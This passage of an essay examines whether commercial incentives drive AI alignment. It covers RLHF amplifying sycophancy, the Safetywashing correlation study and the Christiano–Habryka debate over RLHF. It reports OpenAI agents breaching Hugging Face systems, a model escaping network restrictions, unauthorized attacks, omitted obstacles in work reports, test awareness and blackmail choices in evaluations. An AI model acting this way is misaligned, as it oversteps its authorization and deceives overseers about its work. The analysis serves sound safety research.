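People who rate answers don't have to love flattery for a model to become sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight preference can become a strong tendency. In an idealized form of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ according to

$$\pi_s(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s\, r(x,y)}.$$

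Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $s$ is the strength of the optimization. Since $s$ is the inverse of the penalty $\beta$ in InstructGPT's objective, a larger $s$ lets the model move further from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The symbol $\propto$ means that we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds, and the model has only two answers, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. It starts with a 30% chance of agreeing. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices, with the same loss as InstructGPT's, scores agreement higher than correction by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.41s}$, which is 1.5 when $s$ is 1. The table also shows the opposite case, in which raters choose the correction 60%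 of the time.

| Strength of optimization | Chance of agreeing if 60% of ratings favor agreement | Chance of agreeing if 60% favor correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 0.7% |

Four in ten ratings favored the correction, but the strongly optimized model almost never gives it. The divided ratings become a small difference in reward score, and further training keeps pushing the model toward the higher-scoring answer. This has less effect on a model that starts out confident of the facts. If the model initially agrees only 1% of the time, an optimization strength of 5 raises this to just 7%.

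When there are many possible answers, whether agreement increases or decreases also depends on how strongly raters feel. Weak optimization increases agreement if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones. Raters might mildly prefer most of the agreeing answers but reject a few so firmly that the average favors correction. Under strong optimization, the highest rewards matter more than the average, so a few very appealing flattering answers can be enough to increase agreement.

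Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on these prompts and rarer on the others. So preference training can both increase and reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompt, which may be one reason researchers disagree about its effect.

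The mathematics assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, and the experiments didn't use OpenAI's reward signals, so the paper supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't confirm it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will think the agreeing answer is right. They didn't test this, but it closely fits the GPT-4o case, since people who press ChatGPT's thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts. InstructGPT's labellers had mostly ranked answers to customers' prompts.

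The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 points cancels the raters' bias and keeps agreement at 30%. This only stops training from making the problem worse. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and users often imply their beliefs without stating them. The team, based at Harvard and Boston University, did this alignment research on a fault in commercial models with some public funding from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, and some money from two nonprofits.

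### Users' approval as cause and cure

The speed of the withdrawal is good evidence that public pressure can correct a visible fault. OpenAI had a popular product to protect, and Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. Regulators probably had little to do with a decision made within days, and OpenAI doesn't mention them in its accounts of the withdrawal.

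But users' approval had also helped cause the fault, first as a reward signal and then as the reason to release the model. People approved of individual answers, and many then objected to the overall result. Commercial pressure contributed to both the fault and its correction, and the correction mostly returned users to where they had been before the update.

OpenAI then made a more lasting gain by repairing the release process that had let the update through. It began adding sycophancy tests to that process and promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials looked good. Still, the public noticed this update because the flattery was extreme. A milder version might have kept its good ratings and stayed in place.

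Usage figures would help explain why OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. If people used ChatGPT less while the update was live, losing customers could explain the withdrawal. If they used it more, OpenAI gave up some engagement to protect its reputation or its users. Training the same update without the thumbs-up signal and measuring sycophancy again could test whether that signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's two accounts include neither the usage figures nor this comparison.

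### Agents that went beyond their task

By 2026 OpenAI was selling agents, which use software and other tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. For an agent, following an instruction includes respecting the limits of what the instruction permits. For example, someone who asks an agent to fix a program hasn't given it permission to break into another company's server to do so.

OpenAI's agents repeatedly failed at this during the summer. In July a large group of them left a cybersecurity test and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, the company that had coordinated BigScience. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted improperly with US and Australian government websites. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring.

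In September OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet. Informed by the Hugging Face incident, the company had built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI made this good conduct a selling point, telling customers that they could therefore "delegate tasks with greater confidence".

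The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in 29.2% of the institute's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behavior. Even so, a perfect score on OpenAI's own test evidently didn't mean the problem was solved.

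On 20 September an OpenAI model other than GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be training offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

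### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but on 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, or described its work inaccurately.

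The model had also improved in a way customers want. Jain told the Journal that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

Training for persistence could cause the other faults. Suppose an agent is rewarded for finishing its task and reaches a page it doesn't have permission to open. It may get no reward if it stops to ask, but it gets the full reward if it finds a way around the restriction, unless the developers detect and penalize this. The agent may also score better if it leaves a failure out of its report. This is the same kind of reward gap as in the antibiotics example.

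OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation. It said only that it would investigate the cause of the decline. Its results for GPT-6 Astra also count against any fixed trade-off, since that model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and stayed within its scope better on OpenAI's test.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company had resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also created a central system that monitors what its models are doing internally and can stop them.

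The new model fixed only some of the problems that had worried OpenAI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a passage of the system card in which OpenAI says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The new model's omissions may be less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's false accounts, but OpenAI published no comparison of the two models that would settle this.

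GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. The blogger thezvi argues that similar scores are a step backwards, because tests become more misleading and the stakes rise as models improve.

The conflict between continuing to work and stopping to ask permission persisted after the release. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice for developers whose agents stop too often for confirmation. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything destructive. The advice is sensible, and it leaves each customer partly responsible for deciding when the model should continue and when it should ask.

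### Whether OpenAI's interests caused or prevented the harm

The public found the fault in GPT-4o, but OpenAI's staff found the one in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had the model. OpenAI also kept its 2025 promise to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even while it was competing closely with Anthropic and, by November, raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If OpenAI held the model back for commercial reasons, the decision is stronger evidence for the incentive claim than the GPT-4o withdrawal.

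Commercial interests could well have motivated OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A business can't safely delegate work to an agent that ignores its limits, and another incident after the summer's would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI also lost less by waiting than it might seem, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released a replacement within two months. But these interests don't protect all kinds of good conduct equally. A company can complain if an agent breaks into its systems, while a customer may never find out that a report left out an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had more of this second fault than GPT-6 Astra. One release can't establish a pattern, but market pressure seems least able to improve this kind of conduct.

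OpenAI could test whether the drive for usefulness created the faults by training a version of GPT-6.1 Astra with less reward for finishing tasks and checking whether it kept to its scope better. Outsiders would need to know whether the company set its safety bar before the summer's incidents, and how it weighed lost sales against legal and reputational risk, to determine what prompted the correction. None of this is public. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report didn't identify them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI was still investigating why GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out obstacles.

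## The safetywashing study: which safety scores rise with capability

GPT-4o's April update and GPT-6.1 Astra each improved in one way and behaved worse in another, but two models can't show how often this happens. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compared dozens of models to find out whether popular safety tests measure anything besides general ability. If a test measures only general ability, a company can train a larger model, get a higher safety score and announce progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

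The study's results also test one part of the incentive claim, that capability work brings alignment with it. If that is true, safety scores should rise as models become more capable. The part about commercial incentives needs other evidence, because a company might pay for safety training that has little to do with capability.

### A capability score for each model

The team tested 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and two sets of math problems. All the models were open, and the largest had 180 billion parameters. The researchers rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. Write $z_{ij}$ for the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. The model's capability score is

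$$C_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}.$$

The weights $w_j$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models' scores out the most, with the constraint that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The resulting score, called the first principal component, accounted for 78% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models, so a model that did well on one of these benchmarks usually did well on the others.

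The team then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are $n$ models without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The invented example below has five models, two capability benchmarks and two safety tests. A rank of 1 is the lowest.

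| Model | Exam | Math | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness (rank) | Resistance to flattery (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | −1.0 (2) | 35 (2) | 60 (4) |
| B | 40 | 10 | −1.5 (1) | 30 (1) | 70 (5) |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.5 (3) | 50 (4) | 55 (3) |
| D | 60 | 40 | 1.0 (4) | 45 (3) | 40 (1) |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 (5) | 60 (5) | 45 (2) |

With only two benchmarks that tend to rise together, each has a weight of about 0.71. Model A's rescaled scores are −1.41 on the exam and 0 on math, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41), or −1.0.

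For truthfulness, only C and D change places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. For resistance to flattery, they add up to 38, so $\rho$ is −0.90. A company that replaced model A with model E could accurately advertise a better truthfulness score, even if it had only made the model more capable.

### Which scores rise and which fall

Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68 among the chat models. The table shows some of their results, with every test scored so that higher is safer. The calibration row uses accuracy on MMLU instead of the capability score.

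| Area | Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench, graded conversations | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena, users' votes | Not tested | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Precise instructions | IFEval | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Keeping to rules under pressure | RuLES, adversarial part | 0.00 | 0.16 |
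| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic's opinion questions | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| Robustness to attack | ANLI | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Robustness to attack | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −0.91 | −0.89 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose strongly with capability. The two measures of human preference are the best evidence for the incentive claim, because they score models on what customers want from an assistant, and more capable models gave people more of it. More capable chat models were also better at following simple, checkable instructions such as a word limit, but they were hardly better at keeping to a rule when a user tried to reinterpret it or disguised a request to break it.

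Some of the "safety" tests whose scores rose with capability are ordinary language tests. ANLI counts as a robustness test because its builders chose questions that fooled the models of the time, but Google had already used it to measure how well FLAN handled entailment. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. In the other version, the text gives the answer, so it tests reading, and scores correlated strongly with capability (0.84 for base models and 0.77 for chat models). BBQ's creators included this second version only for comparison, and Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result.

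Sycophancy got worse with capability in both groups, which fits what Google's researchers had found in untuned PaLM. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the team counted right answers against the model. More capable models know more, including about weapons, so they were almost bound to score worse. That knowledge is dangerous, but the test doesn't measure whether a model would share it with a user.

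A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its refusals. The researchers write that their findings generally changed little between base and chat models, but jailbreaks are an exception. More capable base models were much easier to get harmful answers from. A weak base model may seem safe only because it can't carry out the request, much as GPT-3 failed to give tips on shoplifting. Among chat models, the link between capability and harmful answers was far weaker, probably because developers had trained models of all sizes to refuse. If so, capability alone made the problem worse, and training models to refuse partly offset that effect.

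### Two ways to measure calibration

A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Whether calibration improves with capability depends on how researchers measure it. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. For a model that is always equally confident, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - c)^2 + p(1-p),$$

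where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p$ is how often it is right. Only the first part measures calibration.

Suppose one model is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is always 99% sure but is right only 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10, which looks much better. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. RMS calibration error, which leaves out the second term in these sums, had a correlation of only 0.20.

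Chat models were also worse calibrated than base models, with an RMS error 11.5% higher on average. Anthropic defined an honest assistant partly as one that conveys how sure it is, so post-training seems to have made models less honest in this respect while making them more useful.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

More capable models did better on ETHICS, which asks models to judge everyday moral situations, but they also repeated users' opinions more often. On MACHIAVELLI, which tests how models act in text adventure games, more capable chat models did more harm and sought more power. The correlations between capability and safety scores were between −0.46 and −0.53, although the scores varied little.

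Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may rise with capability, while scores on tests of behavior may not. They warn against assuming this without measuring it, but the distinction fits Anthropic's helpful-only model, which complied with requests it could probably recognize as harmful.

The correlation between capability and scores on TruthfulQA, the test on which InstructGPT's gains had been unclear, depends heavily on the format. For chat models, it was 0.81 when they chose answers from a list. It fell to 0.33 when they wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged whether these were true, and rose again to 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative. So the more capable chat models were only a little more likely to avoid saying something false, but they were much better at giving answers that were both true and informative.

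The gap between knowledge and conduct matters most where people can't check a model's work. The study includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Researchers use both to study scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Scores on both correlated strongly with capability, at 0.78 and 0.89 in chat models. This means more capable models tend to answer more of the questions correctly, but it doesn't show whether a person who can't answer them could tell when the model was wrong, which an oversight experiment would need to test.

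### Objections to the inference

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a summary of the study that several of its authors posted on the forum LessWrong. In a comment on the post, shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about making models safe, so a high correlation between capability and safety scores might reflect years of safety work. Developers could also reverse a negative correlation, for example by removing knowledge of weapons from their strongest models. Anyone who wanted a lower correlation could get one by choosing which models to include.

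Co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. The results for base models partly address the objection. These models have had no post-training, so refusal training and human feedback can't explain why their TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores also rose with capability, though better pretraining data in newer models still could.

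adamk also thought the method works best within one class of models, or even one family, where the training recipe is similar. The published figures pool many families, and not evenly, since eight of the 26 chat models are sizes of Qwen-1.5.

nostalgebraist raised a different problem. A rank correlation can be high even if scores barely change, and nobody could advertise a gain of half a point as a breakthrough. The researchers had mentioned the slope, or how much a safety score rises with capability, but hadn't defined it in their methods. nostalgebraist suggested reporting how much scores vary across models as well as the correlation. adamk largely agreed, adding that a special safety technique would stand out on a test where capability makes little difference.

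None of this makes a strong form of the incentive claim defensible. If safety work confounds the results, some of the apparent benefit of capability is due to that work, and the scores that got worse would probably have been even worse without it.

### Leaving some problems to capability researchers

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety test report its correlation with capability, and that researchers design tests whose scores don't simply follow capability. They also recommend that developers claim progress on safety only if they have improved it by more than capability alone would. They doubt that informal norms, such as comparing methods on the same model, are enough, because later researchers tend to ignore such norms. Members of the team had helped create several of the tests whose scores don't simply follow capability, including WMDP and MACHIAVELLI, but also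 ETHICS, whose scores do.

The forum post goes further and proposes leaving the problems that shrink with capability to capability researchers. This accepts much of the incentive claim. If bigger models make fewer factual mistakes anyway, a safety researcher who works on factual mistakes may add little. But by the same reasoning, the remaining problems need people who work on them for their own sake. The researchers also reject the idea that improvement on half the tests makes AI safer overall, since a model can become more truthful and at the same time more useful to someone building a weapon.

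The division between the two kinds of problem may not last. In a footnote, adamk and colleagues note that truthfulness followed capability less closely in weaker models, and say it is reasonable to expect the same change for sycophancy. If that happens, one of the study's clearest negative results would instead support the incentive claim.

### Results from newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question in *Safety, or Just Capability?* about up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores, then compared it with results from three tests. One counted how often models completed customer-service tasks with tools, another put them in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and the third used jailbreaks. The team later added newer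 models to the two safety tests.

| Behavior | Correlation with capability, first group | Enlarged group |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More capable models tended to perform tasks better, but they did not consistently behave better. Both safety figures were more favorable in the enlarged group, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the relationship between capability and conduct changed.

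The models again showed a gap between knowledge and conduct. Their accuracy at judging whether another agent's recorded actions were unsafe, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores. The stronger models in the first group were better at recognizing unsafe actions, but this evidently didn't make them less likely to choose blackmail.

Among models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores often differed in safety depending on the developer. This suggests that what a developer does beyond raising capability matters a lot, whether its motive is safety or business. Wang and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't causal and that each developer contributed only a few models.

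Their work also shows that small samples can mislead. They found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the safety tests with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, so their largest correlations are probably reliable, but it would be unwise to read much into the small ones.

"Safety" may not be a single quantity that rises or falls with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying ability accounts for 47% of the variation, and three account for 77%. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. But models that do well on these two tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations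 of −0.67 to −0.77). So a developer can't tell from a high refusal score alone whether a model recognizes harm or just refuses more of everything.

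## Whether incentives would have produced it anyway

Comparing safety scores with capability scores can't show what companies would have done if alignment researchers had worked on something else. Alignment researchers may invent a method that companies would have developed a little later for their own reasons. Most of the argument about this has been over RLHF, because alignment researchers did much of the early work on it and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT.

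### Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. By January 2023, some people who worried about AI risk thought this work had done more to speed up AI than to make it safer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explained why he still supported the work.

He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble because people may be unable to judge an action's consequences, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in these deeper problems.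 He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start fixing its flaws.

The work led fairly directly to InstructGPT. Christiano's manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with real human feedback instead of a simulation of it. Geoffrey Irving started a team that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and a follow-up made the method seem ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to use the method in products.

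Christiano thought his critics exaggerated RLHF's commercial importance. He wrote that imitation learning (here, SFT on good examples) "works nearly as well" and that cruder fixes could correct many obvious faults. The more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have done it. He later added a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

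OpenAI's results suggest that "nearly as well" overstates how good the model trained only on demonstrations was, since labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT. But those labellers weren't deciding what to buy, and customers might have paid almost as much for the demonstration-only model. LIMA also gave good answers without any RLHF.

Christiano wanted researchers to justify each project by arguing that it addresses an important failure, rather than assume that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. His examples included training systems to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the answer, and studying models that seem to have information their answers don't give the user. By this standard, a company that uses RLHF to make a chatbot more pleasant may have made no progress on alignment.

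### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI.

Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for the public, while OpenAI had offered GPT-3 through an API meant for developers. Most people also hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3, and he expected them to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought a ChatGPT trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

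Two of OpenAI's earlier models allow a rough comparison of SFT and RLHF. The company apparently trained text-davinci-002 by SFT on outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF made a real but modest difference. Another commenter had tried text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT much better at conversation. But OpenAI may also have changed other things between these models, including the pretraining data, so neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF.

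Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards some users in early 2023. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if so, the next best method after RLHF had produced a chatbot too unreliable to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. These arguments rely on a guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, so they don't settle much.

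One commenter suggested that RLHF might only modestly improve a model's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that bad answers weigh heavily when a company decides whether to release a chatbot. If so, Christiano could be right about the average answer and Habryka about what made the product safe to sell.

By the end, they disagreed less than they had first seemed to. Habryka guessed that total AI investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI between one and four weeks closer. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building very capable systems. He also worried about large companies joining the race, because he thought they would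 be less careful than the existing leaders. Both estimates are guesses about the effect of the whole release, and RLHF was only one part of it.

### Who else would have built it

Christiano had no doubt that someone would have used RLHF sooner or later. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have come up with RLHF or something equally good without help.

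Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, so his team can't show what people without that motive would have done. RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced would be better evidence. The only other RLHF team Habryka knew of at a comparable laboratory was Anthropic's, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI.

The history of instruction tuning partly supports both answers. Google, BigScience and OpenAI all trained models to follow instructions at about the same time, largely independently, so that step didn't depend on any one group. But Google, which had more than enough money and skill to use RLHF, published Flan-PaLM in October 2022 without training it on human feedback. Companies were evidently not all rushing to adopt RLHF on their own, though Google might still have adopted it eventually.

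Sam Marks, who described himself at the time as a newcomer to the subject, discussed the same problem with another forum user. The user tentatively suggested that big AI companies would obviously train on human feedback to get the behavior they wanted, so safety researchers should leave RLHF to them and study the problems it wouldn't solve. Marks agreed as a rule of thumb, but pointed out that ten years earlier, people working on alignment could hardly imagine how to put human values into a reward function. He counted it as progress that everyone now expected companies to use something like RLHF, and he took Christiano's account to imply that safety researchers had helped speed up its adoption.

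Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and had sped up dangerous capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is that something gets done sooner or differently. Early research could also steer companies towards a cleaner method, in which developers can change what the reward favours, and away from some hack that happened to work first.

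He did concede one argument against his impact. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well on models like GPT-3. To give interesting results, techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He could perhaps have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

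Christiano's reply to the dilemma seems logically right to me, but it makes credit for the early work hard to measure. If RLHF would have arrived anyway, that work is worth whatever people learned or built in the time it saved, and nobody knows how much time that was.

### When a company pays for good conduct

A simple model helps to separate the properties that companies would pay for from those they might not. Suppose a company gives its AI model some property when the expected private return exceeds the cost:

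$$qG > c.$$

Here $G$ is what the company gains if other people notice the property, including sales, avoided lawsuits and a better reputation, $q$ is the chance that they notice, and $c$ is the cost of adding the property, including lost performance and delay. The total benefit to society, $S$, doesn't affect the company's decision. If $qG < c < S$, the property is worth having but the company won't add it.

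The numbers below, in millions of dollars, are only illustrative.

| Property | $q$ | $G$ | Return, $qG$ | Cost, $c$ | Benefit to society, $S$ | Does the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 5 | 150 | Yes |
| Refusing to help with crimes | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| Admitting uncertainty | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 60 | No |
| Behaving well when nobody can check | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | No |

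Users notice at once whether a model follows instructions, and training InstructGPT cost little compared with training GPT-3. Once companies knew the method worked, they had strong reasons to use it.

A developer may earn only a modest return when its model refuses to help with crimes, because that return doesn't come from the person asking, but safety data are cheap. If refusals cost the company in the table $20 million instead of $1 million, it would stop paying for them, even though society would still gain $100 million. Developers who give a model away may gain so little from refusals that they skip even a cheap fix, as several did.

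Admitting uncertainty is harder to sell. A user may learn only much later that a confident answer was wrong, and people who rate answers can prefer the confident one. Its commercial value probably varies a lot between customers. A law firm that has filed a document citing invented cases will care more about calibration than someone asking for film trivia, so companies may improve it first for the customers whom mistakes hurt most.

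For conduct that nobody can check, $q$ is close to zero almost by definition. The gain can still be very large, because a company could lose most of its business if customers discovered that its systems had deceived them. In the table, raising $q$ from 0.01 to 0.15 would raise the return from $5 million to $75 million, which is more than the cost. Researchers who find ways to check a model's conduct can therefore create a new incentive. Disclosure can help too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* argues that more openness about how companies reduce risks would improve their incentives and help outsiders hold them accountable.

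Companies' willingness to pay for RLHF now doesn't show that they would have paid to invent it. A model based on commercial incentives leaves out people who fund work for other reasons. OpenAI funded Christiano's early work before RLHF mattered much commercially, and that work lowered the cost for every company that used the method later.

### Whether fixes for visible faults carry over

If the methods a company uses to fix visible faults also work on tasks that can't be checked, the company might get good conduct on those tasks without funding it separately. Christiano and Stephen Casper debated a closely related question in a pair of forum posts.

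In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano accepted that researchers can learn from applying alignment techniques to current systems, and that this may help prevent much worse failures. But he worried that companies would use the techniques to make extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots. People frustrated by these chatbots might conclude that alignment just meant making AI inoffensive, and oppose alignment work.

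In a reply post, Casper agreed about the risk of a backlash but thought a bigger cause of it was that people focused on existential risk often dismissed work on present harms. He argued that those harms matter in themselves, and that working on them would win allies and produce useful tools. For example, making self-driving cars safe requires ways to detect unusual situations, and building good recommender systems requires ways to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want.

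Christiano agreed with most of this but doubted his own research would do much for cars. He worried about a model that reports what a person would say instead of what is true, and about a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently once it thinks it is free to act. The first problem is unlikely to be serious for a car, because its developers can check whether there was a pedestrian in the road. He also thought cars had far more pressing problems.

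Casper answered that any misaligned model has some inputs that make it behave badly, so a tool that finds hidden deception should also find ordinary bugs. Even if he is right, the incentive claim depends on the reverse, that tools built to find ordinary bugs will also find deception. A company whose products fail only in visible ways has little reason to build a tool for models that recognize tests. That incentive may be changing, since GPT-6.2 Astra, a commercial product, showed more signs of recognizing tests.

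### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

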